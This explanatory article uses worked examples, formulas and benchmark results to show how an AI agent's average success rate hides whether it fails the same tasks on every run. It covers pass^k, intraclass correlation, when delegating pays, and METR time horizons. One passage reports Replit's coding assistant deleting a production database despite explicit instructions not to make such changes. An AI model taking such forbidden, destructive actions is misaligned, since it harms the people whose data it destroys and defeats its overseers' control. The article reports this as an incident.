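# What an AI agent's average success rate hides: whether it fails on the same tasks each time

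## How one average can describe two different agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database, to work through a task in many steps. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a check that marks the attempt as a success or a failure. They usually publish one percentage, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded. That percentage doesn't show whether the agent would succeed on the same tasks again, which anyone deciding what work to give it needs to know.

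A *task* is a single problem with fixed inputs and a fixed criterion for success, and a *run* is one attempt at it. The *per-task success rate*, p, is the probability that the agent succeeds on a given task. Because p can't be observed directly, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, estimate it by running the task N times and dividing the number of successes by N. They also point out that p depends on both the agent and the task, so another agent may have a quite different p on the same task. The *average success rate*, m, is the mean of p over all the tasks in the set.

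### Ten tasks, five runs each

Two idealised agents attempt the same ten tasks. The *fixed-subset agent* always succeeds on five of them (p = 1) and always fails on the other five (p = 0). The *coin-flip agent* has a 50% chance of success on every task (p = 0.5). Both have an average success rate of 50%. Five runs per task might give the results below, where 1 is a success and 0 is a failure. The coin-flip results are invented but typical.

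| Task | Fixed-subset agent, runs 1–5 | Successes | Coin-flip agent, runs 1–5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 0 0 1 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 |
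| 9 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 4 |
| All | | 25 of 50 | | 25 of 50 |

In run 1, both agents succeed on tasks 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 and fail on the rest. Some fixed-subset agent would match any results the coin-flip agent gets in a single run, so no analysis of single-run data can distinguish the two.

A second run almost always distinguishes the two agents. The fixed-subset agent repeats all ten of its results, while the coin-flip agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers on agents give a score from a single run per task.

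Judging a single task takes more runs than judging the whole set. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task (p = 0.5), five runs will all give the same result 1 time in 16. Among ten such tasks, there is a 48% chance that at least one will look as if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it. Milletarì and Kundu likewise caution that N successes in N runs does not prove that p is exactly 1, and that zero successes does not prove that p is exactly 0.

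### Why the same agent gets different results

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. Runs can still differ in practice at temperature 0, although this setting should make them identical.

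Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Computers round when they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can change with how many requests the server processes together, which depends on other users' activity. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks.

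A difference of one token can change whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues ran an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature 0 on the same task, adding a method to part of the web framework Django. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for the relevant class and the other with a plan to check the source code. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The other searched a whole directory and produced a working fix.

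Some of the randomness comes from outside the model. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list web services that are slow or limit requests, tools that return errors, rules about time limits and retries, and graders that accept approximate matches. All of these affect p, the agent's chance of succeeding at a task. When p = 0.5, such chance events change the result about half the time, but when p = 0, they never lead to success.

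### Splitting the variance

If X is the result of running a task drawn at random from the set once, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then the mean of X is the agent's average success rate, m. Since X is always 0 or 1, X² equals X, so the variance of X is m − m², or m(1 − m). This is 0.25 for every agent with a 50% average, including both idealised agents.

Two agents with the same average can differ in where the variance in their results comes from. Some of it comes from differences in the success rate p between tasks, which Var(p), the variance of p across tasks, measures. The rest is chance between runs of the same task. A task with success rate p has run-to-run variance p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5.

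To see that the two parts add up to the total, start with the chance part. The mean of p(1 − p) is the mean of p minus the mean of p². The mean of p is m. The mean of p² is m² + Var(p), which is just the definition of variance rearranged. So:

mean of p(1 − p) = m − m² − Var(p)

Moving Var(p) to the other side gives the split:

m(1 − m) = Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)

This is an example of the law of total variance, which Milletarì and Kundu use to calculate error bars for benchmark scores.

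The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = Var(p) / m(1 − m)

Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree, and Mustahsan and colleagues propose using it for agents. If you draw a task and run the agent on it twice, the ICC is the correlation between the two results, because the two runs share only the task's success rate.

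For the fixed-subset agent, every p is 0.5 away from the mean, so Var(p) = 0.25 and the ICC is 1. For the coin-flip agent, every p is the same, so Var(p) = 0 and the ICC is 0. A mixed agent that always solves three of the ten tasks, never solves another three, and has an even chance on the remaining four also averages 50%. Six of its p values are 0.5 away from the mean and four equal the mean, so Var(p) = 6 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.15, and the ICC is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.

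Real agents look more like the mixed one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 20 runs of each of the 507 tasks in *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark of business workflows. GPT-5.2's average success rate was 46%. It failed all 20 runs on 77 tasks, succeeded in all 20 on 44, and succeeded in some runs and failed in others on the remaining 386.

An ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent, and it means little without the average success rate. An agent with p = 0.99 on every task has an ICC of 0, the same as the coin-flip agent, even though it almost always succeeds. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate the proper use with two evaluations that both average 73% but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. The standard deviation of the per-task success rates is about 36 percentage points in the first evaluation and 24 in the second.

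Noise can also distort the estimate, because observed success rates vary from task to task even when the true rates are all equal. In the table above, the coin-flip agent's observed rates range from 20% to 80%, and using them directly in the formula gives an ICC of 0.17 when the true value is 0. Subtracting the variation that five runs per task would produce by chance brings the estimate down to about 0.

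### Succeeding at least once, and succeeding every time

Two other measures express the same information in a more practical form. For one task with success rate p, the chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over tasks gives *pass@k*. The chance that all k runs succeed is p^k, and averaging that over tasks gives *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k".

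Programmers were already using pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick the working attempt out of a batch. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, added pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer gets one attempt and each attempt has to be right. At k = 1 both measures equal the average success rate. At k = 3 the agents come apart:

| Agent | Average | ICC | pass@3 | pass^3 |
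|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-subset | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed | 50% | 0.6 | 65% | 35% |
| Coin-flip | 50% | 0 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Retrying doesn't help the fixed-subset agent, because it fails the same five tasks every time. Requiring three successes in a row doesn't lower its success rate either. The coin-flip agent gains a lot from retries but almost never gets through a long series of attempts without a failure.

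One has to compute p^k for each task and then average the results. Cubing the overall average instead gives 12.5% for every agent in the table, which is correct for the coin-flip agent but only a quarter of the true value for the fixed-subset agent. Milletarì and Kundu warn about this shortcut in general terms.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per trial, which has a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. This is easy to misread as applying to any agent that averages 75%, but it holds only for a single task with p = 0.75. Across a set of tasks with an *average* of 75%, pass^3 (the chance of passing all three trials) can be anywhere from 42%, if all the tasks are alike, to 75%, if the agent always solves three quarters of them and never the rest. The guide also describes pass@k (the chance of passing at least one of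 k trials) as approaching 100% and pass^k as falling to 0% by k = 10. The coin-flip agent fits this description, at 99.9% and 0.1%, but the fixed-subset agent stays at 50% on both measures for any k.

Since p is unknown, researchers estimate both measures from counts. If a task has c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Task 4 in the coin-flip column has four successes in five runs. Four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 0.4. Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. Counting groups for all ten tasks in the coin-flip column gives a pass^3 of 11% and a pass@3 of 89%, close to the true 12.5% and 87.5%.

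Two agents with the same average and ICC can still differ in pass^k. An agent with p of about 0.89 on five tasks and 0.11 on the other five has the same 50% average and ICC of 0.6 as the mixed agent, and the same pass^3 of 35%. But at k = 10, the mixed agent still has a pass^k of 30% because there are three tasks it never fails, while the other agent's pass^k drops to 15% because it has no fully reliable task.

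### Repeating a failure and foreseeing it

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that "fails predictably on specific tasks" from an equally accurate one that fails at random. "Predictably" can mean that a failure is repeatable or that it is foreseeable. A *repeatable failure* happens again when someone reruns the task. A *foreseeable failure* is one that someone could have predicted before the first run, from a visible feature of the task or the agent's own estimate of its chances. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency across reruns separately from how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

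A failure that happens every time may not have a recognisable cause. Anthropic describes a defect found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for the file in one particular place.

Suppose all ten tasks had this defect, and an agent always saved its scripts in the same folder. The tests check that folder on five tasks and a different one on the other five. The agent therefore fails the same five tasks every time, which makes it a perfect fixed-subset agent with an ICC of 1. But nothing in the task descriptions shows which five it will fail, and the agent has no reason to be less confident about them. A careful reader who knew the average would have to give each task a 50% chance of success, which is also the right forecast for the coin-flip agent.

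A faulty test is the clearest case, but a bug would have the same effect if fixing it required a fact that the agent lacks and the bug report doesn't mention. By contrast, anyone who knows that an agent cannot read images can foresee that it will fail to copy figures from a scanned invoice.

The variance split limits how accurately anyone can predict an agent's results. Suppose a forecaster gives each task a probability of success before the run, and each forecast is scored by its squared difference from the result. A forecaster who knows only the average will have a mean error of m(1 − m). One who knows every p will still have a mean error equal to the mean of p(1 − p), because results vary by chance between runs. The ICC is therefore the largest share of the first forecaster's error that any knowledge of the tasks could remove. It is 100% for the fixed-subset agent, 0% for the coin-flip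 agent and 60% for the mixed one.

Rerunning tasks doesn't show how much of that share a real forecaster captures. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts before running the agent. In the example of the misplaced scripts, a forecaster who reads only the task descriptions captures none of it, and the only way to find out which five tasks fail is to try them.

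## What a user can learn from trying each agent

In a made-up example, a user has 20 tasks that come up every week. The user gains 1 point when an agent succeeds at a delegated task and loses 2 when it fails, because a bad result takes time to find and repair. Doing the task alone counts as 0. The user can choose either the fixed-subset agent or the coin-flip agent, and knows that each averages 50% on these tasks, but not which ten the fixed-subset agent can do.

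### When delegating pays

If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 2, delegating a task with success rate p gains p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, on average. This is positive only when p is above 2/3. More generally, if a success gains g and a failure loses l, p has to be above l / (g + l) for delegation to gain anything on average. If a failure loses nine times what a success gains, p has to be above 90%.

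The value of 0 for doing the task alone already includes the user's own effort and mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) counts them separately. In its worked example, a success is worth 8 to a worker and a failure is worth −6. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Delegating without checking the result lowers the average value by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, but it is still the better choice if doing the task by hand takes effort worth more than 1.4. Except at an exact tie, the best policy is to delegate such a task always or never, so a small change in the success rate can reverse the decision. In the constructed case, the user should always delegate at p = 0.67 and never at p = 0.66.

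A user who knows only the 50% average expects to lose 0.5 on each delegated task, so trying all 20 tasks once loses 10 on average. What the user learns in return differs greatly between the two agents.

With the fixed-subset agent, ten tasks succeed and ten fail in the first week. From then on, the user delegates only the ten that succeeded, for a gain of 10 a week, or 0.5 per task averaged over all 20. The second week makes up for the loss in the first, and after ten weeks the user is 80 ahead.

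The coin-flip agent also succeeds on about ten tasks in the first week, but delegating those ten again loses 5 on average. Further trials don't help and can mislead, because every task has p = 0.5 and none is worth delegating. After three weeks, two or three of the 20 tasks will typically have succeeded every time by chance, and a user who keeps delegating them will go on losing an average of 0.5 per task.

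*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyzes the economics of this problem. A "blind" user knows only an AI's average reliability, while a "calibrated" user knows its reliability on each task. Gans shows that a calibrated user can profit from an AI that a blind user should refuse. In the constructed case, knowing each task's success rate p is worth 0.5 per task with the fixed-subset agent and nothing with the coin-flip agent. With an agent whose success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, that knowledge would be worth 1/6, or about 0.17, per task.

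### How far one result should move a forecast

Real agents fall between the two extremes, so one result should usually move the user's forecast part of the way toward that result, and the ICC determines how far.

Suppose the user draws a task at random and runs it twice. The chance that both runs succeed is the mean of p², which equals m² + ICC × m(1 − m). Dividing by m, the chance that the first run succeeds, gives:

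chance of success after a success = m + ICC(1 − m)

The chance of a failure followed by a success is the mean of p(1 − p), which equals m(1 − m)(1 − ICC). Dividing by 1 − m, the chance that the first run fails, gives:

chance of success after a failure = m(1 − ICC)

Each forecast is a weighted average of the old average and the new result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The ICC is the weight on the new result, so it is also the gap between the forecast after a success and the forecast after a failure.

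For an agent that averages 50%:

| ICC | Chance of success after a success | Chance of success after a failure | Value of delegating again after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 0 |
| 2/3 | 83% | 17% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | +1 |

With these payoffs, the break-even ICC is 1/3. Below that, a single success does not justify delegating the task again.

These formulas hold however the success rates are distributed, but forecasts from two or more results depend on the shape of the distribution. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has parameters α and β and a mean of α / (α + β). *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard rule for updating it: after C successes in N runs, add C to α and N − C to β. An average of 50% and an ICC of 1/3 correspond to α = β = 1,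 which makes all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The forecast is then (C + 1) / (N + 2), or 75% after two successes in two runs and 86% after five in five.

A user can get the ICC from two published numbers. Since pass^2 is the mean of p²:

ICC = (pass^2 − m²) / m(1 − m)

An agent with an average of 50% and a pass^2 of 40% has an ICC of 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Dividing pass^2 by the average directly gives the chance that the agent will succeed again on a task after succeeding once, here 80%.

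Counts of tasks that an agent always or never solves give a rougher answer. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% on the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, with 231 tasks solved in all 20 runs and 147 in none. The other 129 must have averaged about 50%. If the agent had a 50% chance on each of them, the ICC would be about 0.74, and any spread among them would raise it. So after one success on a Thinkingbox task, a user can expect the agent to solve it again with a probability of roughly 89% or more. After one failure, the chance of success is roughly 15% or less.

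### How many runs to make, and when to stop

Suppose the user knows that p is either 0.5 or 0.9 for a task, and thinks the two values are equally likely. Delegating the task loses 0.5 on average if p = 0.5 and gains 0.7 on average if p = 0.9.

A user can't reliably tell from five runs whether an agent's chance of success on a task is p = 0.5 or p = 0.9. If the user accepts a task after four or more successes, they will accept 19% of the p = 0.5 tasks and reject 8% of the p = 0.9 tasks. Getting both error rates below 10% takes nine runs, with at least seven successes required to accept a task. Getting both below 5% takes 13 runs, with at least ten successes required.

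Nine runs of a p = 0.5 task lose 4.5 on average, more than six runs of a p = 0.9 task would earn at 0.7 each. The user can avoid much of this loss by updating the odds that the task is p = 0.9 after every run. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. At even odds, the first try is worth 0.1 on average, so it is worth making even if the user learns nothing from it. After one failure the odds are 5 to 1 against p = 0.9, and the next try loses 0.3 on average. Three successes in a row would then make the task worth delegating again.

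Whether to make those extra tries depends on how many more times the task will come up. Working backwards from the task's last occurrence shows that the best policy after a failed first try is to try again only if the task will come up at least eleven more times.

Gans describes an "abstention trap", in which users avoid the tasks an AI used to fail and so never discover that a newer version can do them. Suppose an update lets the fixed-subset agent solve five of the ten tasks it used to fail, without making it worse at any others. A user who retried all ten would lose 5 in the first week and then gain an extra 5 every week.

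### Retries and checks reverse the ranking

So far, the user has found out about failures too late to avoid the loss. Now suppose the user can easily check whether a result is right before anyone uses it. The user runs the agent up to three times on each task and does the task without the agent if all three runs fail.

With a check, the coin-flip agent goes from useless to the better of the two. Its pass@3 of 87.5% means it completes an average of 17.5 tasks a week, while the fixed-subset agent stays at 50%, or 10 tasks a week.

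The coin-flip agent's advantage also depends on the cost of checking its runs. It needs 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 runs per task on average, and the user has to check each one. If a success is worth 1 and a check costs c, the agent yields 0.875 − 1.75c per task. The fixed-subset agent yields 0.5 and needs no checks once the user knows which tasks it can do. The coin-flip agent is therefore better only if a check costs less than about 0.21, roughly a fifth of the value of a success.

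Two real models show the same trade-off. On Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 57.4%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. But Kimi-K3 solved only 68 tasks in every one of its 20 runs, compared with 231 for GPT-6 Astra, even though it solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71%. At these rates, a user with 20 tasks would find that GPT-6 Astra always solves about nine and never solves about six, while Kimi-K3 always solves about three and never solves about one. GPT-6 Astra suits a user who has to trust the first result. Kimi-K3 could suit a user who can check the results and retry many times, if three conditions hold.

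**Retries have to be independent.** *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that repeating each step until it passes a check completes multi-step work without errors, provided that the check is perfect, every attempt is fresh and independent, and retries are unlimited. With an error rate of ε, this takes 1 / (1 − ε) attempts per step on average, or two for the coin-flip agent. The proof requires ε to be below 100%, so it doesn't cover the ten tasks that the fixed-subset agent always fails. Retries stop being independent if a second run starts with whatever the first one left behind. Thinkingbox resets its database before each attempt, but a company can't easily do that with live customer records.

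**The check has to catch failures.** Suppose it accepts every correct result but also a fraction f of the failures, and each accepted failure costs the user 2. Each run of the coin-flip agent is then worth 0.5 − f on average. That is less than the fixed-subset agent is worth once f exceeds about 18%, and the user loses money once f exceeds 50%.

Simple checks do much worse than that. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examines 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent finished with a normal closing message. In 81%, it had also used a tool that changes records. In 67%, both were true and the last tool response showed no error, so a check that relied on all three signs would miss two thirds of the failures.

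With an imperfect check, more retries can even make results worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the check and a much fuller set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. A correct solution that passed the check scored 1 point, and a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the setting. Even when computing cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with high penalties it could be zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Under the update formula, each failed attempt also lowers the chance that the next will succeed, unless the ICC is 0.

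**A failed run must do no lasting harm.** If every failed run subtracts 2, whether or not the check catches it, each run of the coin-flip agent loses 0.5 on average. Allowing up to three runs then turns a gain of 0.875 per task into a loss of 0.875. In Thinkingbox, 43% of the failed runs left changes in the records that nobody had asked for. Rabanser and colleagues cite a worse case from July 2025, when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A check would have caught that failure only after the data was gone.

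### Tasks that never come up twice

People give an agent the same kind of task repeatedly, but rarely exactly the same task. Next week's invoice comes from another supplier, and next week's bug is in another file. Past results therefore help only if the agent's success rate is similar across tasks of that kind.

The update formula still works, but with a different ICC, the correlation between results on two different tasks of the same kind. This ICC equals the variance of the average success rate across kinds of task, divided by m(1 − m). It can't be higher than the ICC for repeated runs of one task, and it can be much lower.

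Suppose each of the user's 20 tasks is a kind of task, with a new example every week. The fixed-subset agent solves half the examples of each kind, and as with the misplaced scripts, nothing visible distinguishes the two halves. The ICC for single tasks is still 1, but the ICC for kinds is 0, so after a success last week, the chance of success this week is still 50%. The user can predict success no better than with the coin-flip agent, and retrying a failed example doesn't help.

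Users therefore need evidence that an agent tends to get the same result on tasks of the same kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a test on ServiceNow, software that companies use to handle internal requests. The test covered 33 types of task, with ten examples of each that called for the same operation with different records and field values. An agent that used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and worked through a command line succeeded 78.7% of the time. It completed all ten examples for 40.6% of the types. That figure would be about 9% if the type made no difference, so knowing the type helps predict whether the agent will succeed. But the agent still failed at least one example in most types, which could be due to chance or to something particular to the example.

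The command-line agent was much more reliable on some task types than on others. It handled all ten examples for 69% of the types that involved ordering from a catalogue, 55% of those that involved creating a form, and none of those that required reading or computing a value shown on the screen.

A colleague's experience with an agent may not apply to another user either. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tested six agents that operate phone apps, on phones set up for different invented users. The agents succeeded on an average of 50.0% of tasks, but the rate varied by 9 percentage points from one invented user to another, and by 14 points on tasks that involved the user's own records. Wording mattered more. Agents succeeded on 59% of tasks when the instructions were explicit and 41% when they were implicit. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also reports that some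 models are much more sensitive than others to simple rewording of instructions. A user judging which kinds of task an agent can do may therefore need to consider how they word the request.

A user learns more about a kind of task by trying different examples than by rerunning the same one. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because the simulation had sampled only 20 tasks. More runs of the same tasks cannot remove the uncertainty about new ones. The nine-run test for telling p = 0.5 from p = 0.9 also works for the average success rate on a kind of task, if each run uses a new example drawn at random.

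The more ways tasks can vary, the longer a user takes to learn how reliable an agent is across all of them. In one version of Gans's model, similar tasks have similar reliability, and the user always tests the task they are least sure about. After t noisy test results, the greatest remaining uncertainty about any task shrinks at least as fast as (log t)^(d+1) / t, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of ways tasks can differ. Filling in a form with a fixed template has a small d, so a user can soon learn when to delegate it, but open-ended work has a large d and may change faster than the user can learn it.

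## METR's two-hour software tasks: a third always solved, a third never, a third sometimes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert takes. Agents are usually several times faster. METR's main figure is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

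A time horizon has the same ambiguity as an average success rate. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 could be close to an agent that always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest, or to one that has an even chance of solving each task. METR runs each task several times, so its data can show which is closer to the truth.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable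 times and relied on an expert's figure.

The agent makes six independent runs at each task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Some models have had more runs, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight as the typical number. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to the agent's success rates against the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes a human t minutes, the curve gives:

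p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% horizon is h, because p is 1/2 when t = h. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR reported that GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on 137-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks (quoted by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 58% chance of completing a 90-minute task, 44% for a three-hour task and 39% for a four-hour task.

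METR's curve depends only on an agent's average success rate at each task length. If one agent always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, while another succeeded at random on every task, METR would fit the same curve to both as long as their averages at each length matched, however many times it ran each task.

### What GPT-5 did on tasks near its horizon

METR says that a model with a two-hour horizon is "somewhere in between" being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having a 50% chance on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

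If the three groups have success rates of exactly 1, 0 and 0.5, the average is 50% and the variance between tasks is 2/3 × 0.25, or 0.167. The total variance of pass/fail results with a 50% average is 0.25, so the ICC, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, is 0.167 / 0.25, or 2/3.

Chance alone is very unlikely to produce this pattern. Six flips of a fair coin all match about 3% of the time (2 in 64), but GPT-5's six runs all agreed on about two thirds of the tasks. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each of 12 tasks, the probability that all six runs would match on eight or more of them would be less than one in a billion.

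It is much harder to say that GPT-5 will *always* solve the tasks in the top third. An agent with a 0.9 probability of solving a task will succeed in six runs out of six 53% of the time, and one with a 0.1 probability will fail all six just as often. Suppose an agent has a 0.935 probability of success on half of its tasks and 0.065 on the other half. After six runs of each task, it will have always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on a third. That matches METR's breakdown, yet there is no task the agent will always solve. Even on the tasks it is better at, it would succeed in ten runs out of ten only about half the time.

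The number of successes on each mixed task would help distinguish these cases. In the two-group example, most mixed tasks have only one result that differs from the rest, such as five successes and one failure. If the mixed tasks instead have p = 0.5, most should have two, three or four successes.

The ICC is less uncertain than the success rate on any one task. The average success rate is 50% and all six results match on two thirds of the tasks, so the ICC must lie between about 0.66 and 0.76, whatever the distribution of success rates. The low end corresponds to success rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the high end to the two-group example. A user who sees GPT-5 succeed once on a two-hour task can therefore expect about an 83% to 88% chance that it will succeed on that task again.

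These figures don't account for how few tasks are behind the breakdown. METR published GPT-5's horizon before it enlarged the suite in January 2026, and *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours in the original version. Each third of the narrower range is therefore likely to contain five tasks or fewer, and moving one task to another group would change each group's share by at least 7 percentage points. Repeating the runs does little to make up for having so few tasks. At an ICC of 2/3, six runs of each of 12 tasks estimate the average success rate about as precisely as one run of each of 17 different tasks.

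Most of the variation in this range is repeatable, but task length barely helps predict it. GPT-5's fitted success rate falls only from 58% on 90-minute tasks to 44% on 3-hour tasks. Even if half the tasks took 90 minutes and half took 3 hours, a forecaster who knew only the average success rate would reduce their squared error by only about 2% by learning each task's length. Learning GPT-5's success rate on each task would reduce it by about two thirds. A user would need some clue other than length to tell which tasks GPT-5 will solve.

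### A constant risk of failure per minute

Longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turns this idea into a simple model. The agent has the same risk of failing during each minute of human task time, and one failure ruins the whole task. Its success rate then falls in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

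p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, because the agent has to get through two stretches, each as risky as the original task. An agent with a 50% chance on a 137-minute task would have a 25% chance on one twice as long, whereas METR's logistic curve for GPT-5 gives 36% at that length.

Under this model the ratio between any two horizons is fixed. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's original data roughly as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. But the 80% horizons that METR has reported are shorter than the model predicts, and the gap is larger for the later models in this table:

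| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under the half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | about 3 h 50 min |

Under a literal reading of the half-life model, an agent's chance of success depends only on a task's length. The agent would have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon, and six runs of such a task would all succeed or all fail 3% of the time. GPT-5's results rule out that version. Ord does not claim that the risk of failure is exactly constant, and notes that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. If so, each task would have its own half-life, and the curve for the whole suite would be an average of many different exponential curves.

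Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 91 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.22, although it is 0.32 within each group. On 91-minute tasks, the agent has an 88% chance of success in the easier group and a 12% chance in the harder one, so the ICC at that length is 0.57. Unequal difficulty therefore produces both patterns METR observed: an 80% horizon too short to fit a single half-life, and tasks near the 50% horizon that the agent either mostly completes or mostly fails.

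Ord suggests that a similar effect could explain METR's results for humans. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant risk of failure, they would succeed about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better at recovering from mistakes. Or the data may mix people of different ability, each with a constant risk of failure, in which case the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

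The half-life model can hold for individual tasks only if their risk per minute differs greatly. For the two-group agent with success rates of 0.935 and 0.065, the risk per minute is about 40 times as high on the hard tasks as on easy tasks of the same length. With rates of 0.99 and 0.01, it is more than 450 times as high. When the differences are this large, it may be more natural to think of a hard task as having one step that the agent can't do than as having a high risk spread evenly over two hours.

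The difference matters to a user who needs high reliability. Under the half-life model with equal difficulty, GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. If success rates vary widely at each length, it may already be that reliable on some two-hour tasks, but the user would have to find out which ones. METR can't settle this by measuring a 99% horizon. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), by Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length. Kwa also warns that a model's 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it.

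### Other curves through the same data

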